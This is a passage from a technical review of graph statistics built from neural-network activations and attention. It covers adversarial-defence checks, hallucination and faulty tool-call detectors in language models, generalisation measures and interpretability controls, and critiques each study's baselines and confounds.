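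Here too, accuracy was best with large $k$, and the corruption test used the maximum, which connects every pair of images in a batch. Bontonou and colleagues also classified images by a vote among ten neighbours for the network trained with the new loss, but by the highest output score for the cross-entropy network, so the vote itself may have made the first network more robust. Applying the same vote to the cross-entropy network would separate the effect of the loss from that of the vote. They did not test the loss against adversarial attacks.

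### Defences that check the neighbours

Neighbours can also help defend a network after training. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Papernot and McDaniel, describes a method that finds an input's nearest training examples at every layer and lowers the confidence assigned to the prediction if their labels disagree. An attacked image of a cat that the network classifies as a dog might still have cats as neighbours in the early layers, which would reveal the attack.

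Later attacks designed against such defences defeated them. An attacker who knows about the check can search for an image that the network mislabels and whose neighbours have that same wrong label, because the activations that determine the neighbours depend on the pixels. Lu and colleagues found lower modularity under attack, and the DeepNNK experiments showed fewer NNK neighbours, but neither used attacks designed to keep these statistics normal. To find out whether such a statistic can detect attacks, researchers would have to test it against attacks optimised to evade it.

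## Graphs of tokens inside language models

A graph of tokens describes how a language model processes one text, with one node per token. The nodes have no class labels, so statistics such as label variation and graph convexity don't apply. Token order also matters, because in most language models a token's representation depends on the tokens before it. Each prompt has its own graph, so researchers compare statistics of whole graphs, which can differ just because one text is longer than another.

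There are two ways to build a graph of tokens. One joins tokens with similar representations. The other takes its edges from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and treats the representations as graph signals. Most of this work aims to detect hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported by the source material.

### Short paths between unrelated words

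In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) joined two tokens whenever the cosine similarity of their representations exceeded a threshold. The texts were 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of 150 to 300 tokens, which is short for a study of "long-context" processing. In each paragraph, Sayeedi used a separate embedding model to pick two words with very different meanings, at least 20 tokens apart, and counted the edges on the shortest path between them. The table gives results for a late layer of each model.

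| Threshold | Qwen2.5-1.5B: pairs connected | Average path | Phi-3-Mini: pairs connected | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0% | – | 12.3% | 4.93 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 4.93 | 42.0% | 3.60 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 4.34 | 64.2% | 2.16 |

At layer 2, almost no pairs were connected at any threshold. Sayeedi concludes that late layers form small-world networks, which combine tight clusters with short paths.

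The averages leave out unconnected pairs, which make up 92.5% of the pairs in Qwen at a threshold of 0.81. Short paths are also expected in graphs this small. In a random graph of 200 nodes with five neighbours each, two nodes are typically about ln 200 / ln 5 = 3.3 edges apart. Sayeedi reports neither a random-graph baseline nor a measure of clustering.

The contrast between layers may come from the fixed threshold, which has the same weakness as the radius in a radius graph. If all the representations in a late layer point in roughly the same direction, many similarities will exceed 0.81 whatever the words mean.

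The paper's figures also conflict. One table reports that 7.5% of pairs were connected in the Qwen layer, but another gives 92.4% for the same layer and threshold. The distance between the words can't explain the difference, because a third table gives 88.6% for words at least 250 tokens apart.

Sayeedi also used paths to detect hallucinations in answers based on a supplied document. In Qwen, a path connected an entity in the document to one in the answer for 92.4% of answerable prompts. When the document covered a related subject but didn't contain the answer, the figure was 14.8%. A classifier based on these paths had an AUC of 0.89. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, so guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own text, had an AUC of 0.74.

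The classifier may detect only whether the document contains the answer. A correct answer often repeats a name from the document, and two occurrences of a name tend to have similar representations. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt would be a better test.

### Curvature of final-layer tokens

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, built kNN graphs from the final-layer tokens of 1,000 varied texts in several language models. Most tokens had negative Ollivier curvature. They interpret this as a sign of hierarchy, because trees have negative curvature, and use it to argue for language models that compute in hyperbolic (negatively curved) space.

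They describe no control, and a graph can have negative curvature without any hierarchy. If two joined nodes each have ten neighbours and no short loops pass through their edge, its curvature is −1.6. Large random graphs with few edges per node have few short loops, so most of their edges have negative curvature. Comparing the token graphs with random graphs with the same node degrees would show how much of the negative curvature remains to be explained.

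He et al. cite *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024), which also found negative curvature in several models. That study concerns the vectors that models assign to tokens in their vocabulary, so it only indirectly supports a claim about tokens in context.

Shuffling the tokens of each text would be a useful control for both path length and curvature, because it keeps the text's words and length but destroys its order. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for intrinsic dimension, averaging over 20 shuffles of each prompt.

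### Attention weights as edges

Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. Researchers usually average $A$ over the attention heads of a layer and make it symmetric:

$$
W=\tfrac12\,(A+A^\top).
$$

The graph Laplacian $L$ of $W$ has eigenvalues $0=\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots\le\lambda_N$ and unit eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The second eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the Fiedler value. It is 0 if the graph is in separate pieces, and low if only weak edges hold it together. For the six-point graph, it is 0.44.

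Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly along the edges, and those with large eigenvalues vary quickly. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens' representations, the share of their energy in eigenvector $m$ is

$$
p_m=\frac{\|u_m^\top X\|^2}{\sum_r\|u_r^\top X\|^2}.
$$

The high-frequency energy ratio is the share in the upper half of the eigenvectors, and spectral entropy measures how widely the energy is spread:

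$$
\mathrm{HFER}=\sum_{m>N/2}p_m,\qquad
\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m .
$$

Suppose the six points are tokens with one number each. If tokens 1 to 3 have the value 1 and tokens 4 to 6 have −1, only the bridge joins tokens with different values, and 6% of the energy is high-frequency. If token 3 has the value 1, token 4 has −1 and the rest have 0, five of the seven edges join tokens with different values, and 86% of the energy is high-frequency. The entropy is 0.21 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

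### False statements

*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) compared true and false statements in three small models of the GPT-2 family. Contradictions such as "Five is smaller than three" raised high-frequency energy in the last layer from 0.12–0.14 to 0.20–0.22. Other false statements looked much like true ones, apart from a slightly higher Fiedler value. These comparisons used only a few statements of each kind.

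Noël then built a detector that flags a statement if its last-layer Fiedler value is unusually high. On 50 true and 30 false statements, it classified 71 correctly (88.75%), compared with 60 for perplexity. Labelling every statement true would have given 50 correct answers. The test is small, and Noël optimised a separate threshold for each subject area, which can easily account for several extra correct answers out of 80.

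The rule also wouldn't work well on newer models. False statements lowered the average Fiedler value from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B, and lowered it slightly in Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. A detector that flags high values would miss most of these false statements.

### Faulty tool calls

Language models can act as agents by calling external tools, such as a payment system. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), Noël looked for calls that had the right format but contained invented function names or wrong parameters. The main test used 1,000 calls from each of three models, and 20.0% to 21.7% of each model's calls were faulty. The features were the three statistics above and smoothness, which is high when tokens joined by strong attention have similar representations.

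Noël describes single features as near-perfect detectors. For Mistral 7B, entropy at layer 3 caught 196 of the 207 faulty calls (a recall of 94.7%), but only 22.0% of the calls it flagged were faulty (its precision). This implies that it flagged about 890 calls in total (196/0.22).

| Detector for Mistral 7B | Calls flagged | Faulty calls caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 207 | 20.7% |
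| Entropy at layer 3 | about 890 | 196 | 22.0% |
| Perplexity | about 250 | about 122 | 49% |
| Five graph features | about 281 | 170 | 60.5% |

Flagging 890 calls at random would catch about 184 faulty ones, only 12 fewer than the entropy detector caught. The detector also flagged about 88% of the valid calls, so it was barely better than flagging every call. The single feature that caught 98.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's faulty calls was no better, with a precision of 23.6% and an AUC of 0.541.

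The five-feature detector is much more useful, with an AUC of 0.900 compared with 0.79 for perplexity. The best combinations had AUCs of 0.875 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 0.845 for Llama.

These figures may be too high. Four statistics at each of Mistral's 32 layers give 128 features and about 265 million possible sets of five. Noël says calibration used 50 to 100 held-out calls, but reports the best combinations for each model with results on all 1,000 calls. If Noël used those same calls to choose the features, some of the performance is luck, as with the variants of label variation that did well only on the public networks. The method needs labelled calls for calibration, although Noël calls it training-free, and its thresholds don't transfer to other models or very different tools.

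The comparison is also unfair to perplexity for one model, Qwen. Perplexity's AUC there was 0.28, which becomes 0.72 if we reverse the ranking. Noël let calibration choose the direction for the graph features, but took perplexity's 0.28 to mean that it can't discriminate. The graph features still did better than 0.72.

### A larger comparison

*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) tested detectors on six models and six benchmarks. Classifiers trained on Noël's four statistics had an average AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.639 for perplexity. Khazem's method, which describes each layer's eigenvalues with 90 numbers, scored 0.763.

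Other results in the paper make this ranking uncertain. Its ablation tables give an average of 0.798 for the same method over the same 36 combinations, and the difference between the two averages is larger than the method's lead over the four statistics. A classifier trained only on Llama-3-8B also had an average AUC of 0.84 on other models' answers to competition mathematics, which is unexpectedly higher than the 0.68 average for classifiers trained and tested on the same model.

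An earlier method that uses only Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.698. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method's original version doesn't symmetrise the attention matrix. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. The method therefore mostly measures attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention, and captures little of how the graph is connected.

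### Text length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more complex methods do. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that, for one model on one dataset, hallucination rates rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Length didn't explain the performance of every detector in that study, but any of them could be affected by it.

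Graph statistics can easily reflect sequence length. For example, the spectral entropy of a graph of $N$ tokens is at most $\ln N$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 6.0 for 400. Neither Noël's tool-call study nor Khazem reports a control for length, so some of their detectors' performance may come from differences in length.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) did control for length. Its main statistic, conductance, is closely related to the Fiedler value and is low when attention has a bottleneck. Controlling for length lowered AUCs by up to 0.28, but conductance and related measures still had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.84. This is the best evidence that attention graphs contain information about hallucinations beyond what length explains, although an AUC of 0.62 is weak.

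They also prove that statistics like these can't detect the direction of attention. For example, every token might attend to the first one, or the last token might attend to all the others while each of those attends only to itself. After symmetrisation, both patterns give star-shaped graphs that differ only in their edge weights.

### Topic and type of task

Topic can confound a detector, as length can. Llama made faulty calls 61.3% of the time on financial tasks but 21.7% on general ones. In a pool of 1,000 calls of each kind, flagging every financial call would catch 74% of the faulty ones without any information about errors. Noël avoided this by testing the two sets separately, but the general set still contains a mixture of topics.

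The direction of the effect also changes with the task. Faulty tool calls had higher spectral entropy than valid ones, but *Geometry of Reason* (2026), also by Noël, reports that valid mathematical proofs have higher entropy than invalid ones. Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinations were associated with bottlenecks in one dataset, HaluEval, and with overly diffuse attention in another, MedHallu. In Khazem's study, a score that needed no training reversed direction on mathematics. A detector calibrated on one task could therefore do worse than guessing on another.

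In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that the statistics vary with content even when length is fixed. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on number sequences that ranged from constant to periodic to chaotic but had the same number of tokens. Simpler sequences had higher Fiedler values, less high-frequency energy and lower entropy. A detector could therefore be responding to how regular or difficult a prompt is, whether or not the model answers it correctly.

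### Wrong steps in mathematical solutions

*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) uses stricter controls. It tries to find the first wrong step in solutions written by seven language models, and never puts solutions to the same problem in both the training and test sets, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a problem.

They kept the direction of attention and computed a directed version of Forman curvature for every edge. They then added either curvature or simpler attention features to four existing classifiers. The score combines the share of correct solutions with no flagged step and the share of wrong solutions whose first flagged step is the first wrong step.

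| Classifier's original input | Alone | With edge weights | With attention statistics | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph statistics | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Last token of the step, linear classifier | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Last token of the step, small network | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| Every token of the step (ReProbe) | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

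Curvature gave the highest average in every row, but the gains were marginal except for graph statistics and ReProbe. Kim and colleagues tested whether the gains over the original inputs were statistically significant, but did not test the gains over the simpler features.

Length may still contribute to the gain. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) avoids raw edge curvatures partly because they make a detector's features depend on sentence length. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the curvature of an edge includes a term for every later token that attends to the edge's source and every earlier token that its target attends to, so it contains information about both tokens' positions in the text. Summarising the curvatures by their quantiles fixes the number of features but doesn't remove this information. Giving ReProbe each token's position and the length of the text so far would show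 how much of the improvement depends on curvature itself.

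## From correlation to explanation

A statistic tracks a network's behaviour if knowing it helps predict that behaviour. It explains the behaviour only if changing the property it measures, and nothing else, would change what the network does. Most results on nearest-neighbour graphs are about tracking, and a statistic can track accuracy without explaining it.

### Restating class separation

Label variation, modularity and graph convexity all use class labels, and a classifier's task is to separate classes. These statistics may therefore correlate with accuracy almost by definition.

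For the label-variation entry in the 2020 competition, the link can be made exact. Lassance and colleagues set $k=1$ and did not make the graph symmetric, so each image has a single outgoing edge of weight 1, to its nearest neighbour. For ordinary images, the ordered-pair formula then gives

$$
\sigma = 2\times(\text{number of images whose nearest neighbour has a different class}).
$$

This is twice the number of leave-one-out errors made by a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour. For blended images, squared differences between labels replace the count of errors. The entry therefore measured how well a simple classifier works on the layer's activations.

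A linear probe measures much the same thing as a graph statistic, so we should test whether the statistic still helps to predict accuracy on new data once we know the probe's accuracy. For the layer before the output, the network's final step is already a linear classifier, and its accuracy on the training images is the network's training accuracy.

The best evidence that label variation captures more than training accuracy comes from the competition. Training accuracy varied too little there to help much in ranking the networks, yet label variation scored 16.23 on the clothing images. A fairer comparison would be with each network's error rate on the same blended images, which Lassance and colleagues do not report.

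Graphs and probes can also give different results. In the ImageNet network that Doimo and colleagues studied, linear classifiers improved steadily with depth, while the neighbours changed late. The graph contains different information in such cases, but that information isn't necessarily more relevant to behaviour. The next layer computes weighted sums of the activations, as a probe does, so the probe better indicates what the next layer can use.

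### Training settings as a common cause

Suppose deeper networks have lower label variation and also generalise better. Depth may improve generalisation by lowering label variation, or it may affect the two separately. Both cases produce the same correlation, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested about 40 measures of generalisation on over 10,000 convolutional networks, which were trained on two image collections and varied in seven settings. Its basic score was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. It also computed $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings.

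A measure that perfectly detected depth and did no better than chance between networks of equal depth would score 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 in the controlled comparison. The 0.11 would come entirely from depth, which must contribute about $7\times0.11=0.77$ if the other six settings contribute nothing.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object that averages hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks and looked at each measure's worst result. For every measure, some change of settings always moved the generalisation error in the opposite direction to the prediction. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the training set size well, but none did so reliably for network width and depth.

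The competition's scoring guards against both problems by comparing networks with the same settings and keeping the worst result. The smoothness gap in Rosar Kos Lassance's thesis was never tested this way.

Later studies have found the same problem in other measures. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) examined a topological measure of the path that a network's weights follow during training. The paper found that differences in training settings confounded the measure's correlation with generalisation, and that the measure failed for networks trained from poor starting weights.

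In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed one setting at a time in a ResNet-50 trained on clothing images. They tracked the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output. With one optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate brought the path norm back above 100,000, while test error barely changed.

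Zhang and Louis did not test graph statistics. A kNN graph does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, so it should avoid the simplest version of this failure. But a different optimiser can also change the relative sizes of distances. Researchers could check for this by training the same network with two optimisers and seeing whether the graph statistic changes while test error stays the same.

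Some measures survive strict controls. In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) take three training images of one class and have the network classify 2,500 points on the plane through them. Their measure, foreign-class coverage, is the share of this area that the network assigns to other classes. It resembles Euclidean convexity but uses points on a plane instead of along a line.

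On the competition's final tasks, foreign-class coverage scored 25.94 on average, compared with 22.92 for the winner and 9.99 for label variation. The score controls for training settings, but this was not a blind test because the networks were already public. Mouton and colleagues say they don't know what causes class regions to fragment, so their measure predicts generalisation without explaining it.

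### Structure that training did not create

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends running the whole analysis on neural networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything.

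If $B$ random networks give the values $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the trained network gives $T$, the p-value is

$$
p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.
$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach $p=1/21$, or just under 0.05.

Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted copies can change a conclusion. Linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive better than chance. But at every layer, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

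Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M's representations of their names. Probes on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the embeddings were passed through layers with random weights, probes on the output still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better, so the model had learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

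*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. One explanation it considers is that random networks largely preserve structure already present in their inputs. Hehl and colleagues' theorem on wide random layers is a similar result for kNN graphs.

Shuffling the labels is a weak control. On handwritten digits, Doimo and colleagues found that 78% of an image's neighbours in the raw pixels shared its class, compared with about 10% by chance. A layer that copied the pixels would therefore easily beat shuffled labels. To measure what training contributes, researchers need to compare the layer with the input and with an untrained network.

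Other controls are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block creates the structure, and using a partly trained network tests when the structure appears during training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests applying random rotations to the representations, but rotations leave kNN graphs unchanged, so this control is useless for them.

A statistic that fails the untrained-network test may still describe something the network uses, because a trained network can rely on structure that it did not have to create. In another BERT experiment, probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

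### Structure that the network does not use

Training may also create a structure that has no role in the network's output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) states that proving that something exists "rarely tells us much" about whether it is relevant to the network's function.

Even among features the network uses, the share of activation variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned to report both perfectly, including on new inputs. But in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

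These numbers suggest what a kNN graph of that layer would show. Set the total variance to 1, and suppose that each feature takes two equally common values and that the remaining 45% of the variance is independent noise. The average squared distance between two inputs is then

- 0.9 if they share both features,
- 1.1 if they differ only in the hard feature,
- 2.9 if they differ only in the easy feature.

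Neighbours would nearly always share the easy feature, but whether they shared the hard one would depend on how much the noise varied from pair to pair. Label variation could therefore be high for the hard feature even though the network always outputs it correctly.

Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues report that these biases generally persist with dropout and with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

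They also give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The stored values look meaningless at every step, but the computation is correct. This is too slow for most practical uses, and they don't suggest that networks do it. They respond to their own criticism by arguing that analysing representations is still useful, because the easy features it finds do affect behaviour, but it may not give a complete account.

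### How well neighbours reflect behaviour

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 24 similarity measures detect known differences between networks. Three of them use nearest neighbours, and one of these, Jaccard similarity, is closely related to mutual kNN. It divides the number of neighbours shared by two lists by the number of distinct neighbours across both, so lists with an overlap of $o$ have a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$.

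The table gives results for Jaccard similarity on three example networks. The first two rows are rank correlations between networks that differ only in their random seed. The last two rows show how well the measure groups networks by how they were trained, where 1 is perfect grouping. GraphSAGE is a network that classifies the nodes of a graph.

| Test | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
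| Difference in accuracy | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Share of random training labels | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a shortcut in the training data | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. The correlations with output probabilities were significant but moderate, so two networks can have quite different neighbours and still give similar answers. Across all tests, Jaccard similarity was the best measure for image networks and linear CKA was the best for language models.

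### The same output from a different graph

A small change to the six-point example shows exactly how the geometry of activations can differ from the network's behaviour. The layer has one neuron, with activations 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the next layer assigns an input to class B if this activation exceeds 2.75. We add a second neuron that responds to something irrelevant, such as brightness. Its activations are 0, 5 and 11 for inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the same for inputs 4, 5 and 6. The next layer gives this neuron a weight of zero.

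The network's output is unchanged for every possible input, but with $k=2$ each input's nearest neighbour in the graph now belongs to the other class.

| | Original layer | With the unused neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 7 | 7 |
| Edges between classes | 1 | 3 |
| Label variation | 2 | 6 |
| Modularity | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Inputs classified correctly | 6 | 6 |

An unused neuron could also improve the statistics. If its activation were 0 for class A and 10 for class B, the graph would split into two triangles and modularity would rise to 0.5, again without changing the output.

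In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study weight changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of these changes can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the network's activations. Using these changes, they built networks that compute exactly the same function but whose tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

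Networks without nonlinearities have even more freedom. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of two layers, then for any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$
(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1 .
$$

$Q$ stretches and shears the hidden representations without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping its answers the same.

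These examples limit what we can explain with a graph. Accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, so if we can change the graph without changing any output, the graph cannot be what makes the finished network accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues make the same point about a linear classifier. The length of its weight vector can appear in a valid bound on its error, but doubling it changes none of the classifier's decisions.

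Geometry can still matter when the network changes. Two networks with the same outputs may learn differently in fine-tuning, and Lampinen and colleagues note that biases in a representation can affect later learning. It is therefore more plausible that a pretrained model's convexity affects its performance after fine-tuning than that label variation affects a finished network's accuracy.

The best reply to these constructions is that training may rarely produce them. Braun and colleagues found that networks that tolerate random changes to their weights must use representations that reflect the task. Neither tolerance of noisy inputs nor low error on new data requires such representations.

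The example with the unused neuron shows why. If we add independent noise of equal size to the outgoing weights, the variance of the output error is proportional to the sum of the squared activations. For input 3, this sum is $2^2=4$ in the original layer and $2^2+11^2=125$ with the unused neuron, about 31 times as large. Theiss and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest possible weights determines the geometry and scales each feature according to its contribution to the output. Ordinary training pushes towards small weights only to some extent, so we have to measure how closely the geometry of real networks reflects their function.

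*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that representations similar enough for reconstructing the input are also similar for every task that depends only on the input. Similarity for one such task doesn't imply similarity for reconstruction, because two networks can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task. A high mutual kNN score doesn't guarantee similarity across tasks, because sharing a few nearest neighbours is a much weaker condition than similarity for reconstruction.

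### What each kind of test can establish

If a statistic predicts the behaviour of held-out networks (ones that played no part in its design), its success is unlikely to be an accident of tuning. Such a prediction can be enough for practical uses such as choosing between networks, but it doesn't show that the statistic causes anything, and it may fail for networks trained in a new way.

Comparing a graph statistic with null baselines can rule out alternative explanations for it. Shuffled labels rule out a graph unrelated to the classes, untrained networks rule out structure that comes from the data or the architecture, and random graphs with the same degrees rule out an effect of hubs alone. A statistic that beats all three baselines may still describe structure that the network does not use.

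Ablation removes a neuron or layer to test whether the output depends on it, leaving the rest of the network in place. It doesn't isolate a geometric property, because the removed part usually does several things. For example, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* notes that ablating single neurons cannot show whether a network needs neurons that respond selectively to one class.

When removing a node does no damage, the result is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two nodes each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing one node doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Setting one node to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the node matters.

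A similar intervention would test the edges of a kNN graph by replacing one input's activations with those of its nearest neighbour and checking whether the output changes. In the example with the unused neuron, inputs 1 and 4 are nearest neighbours, but giving input 1 the activations of input 4 changes the answer from A to B. In a real layer, moving the activations the same distance in random directions would provide a baseline for the change in output.

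Changing a statistic during training and measuring the effect on behaviour comes closest to testing a causal claim. But Jiang and colleagues argue that a failure to improve generalisation is weak evidence against the claim, because the penalty used to change the statistic may make the network harder to train, or ordinary training may already control the same property.

A positive result also needs controls, such as networks trained with an equally strong penalty computed from shuffled labels. If only the networks whose penalty used the true labels improved, and they improved more when the statistic moved further, that would be good evidence that class arrangement affects what the network learns.
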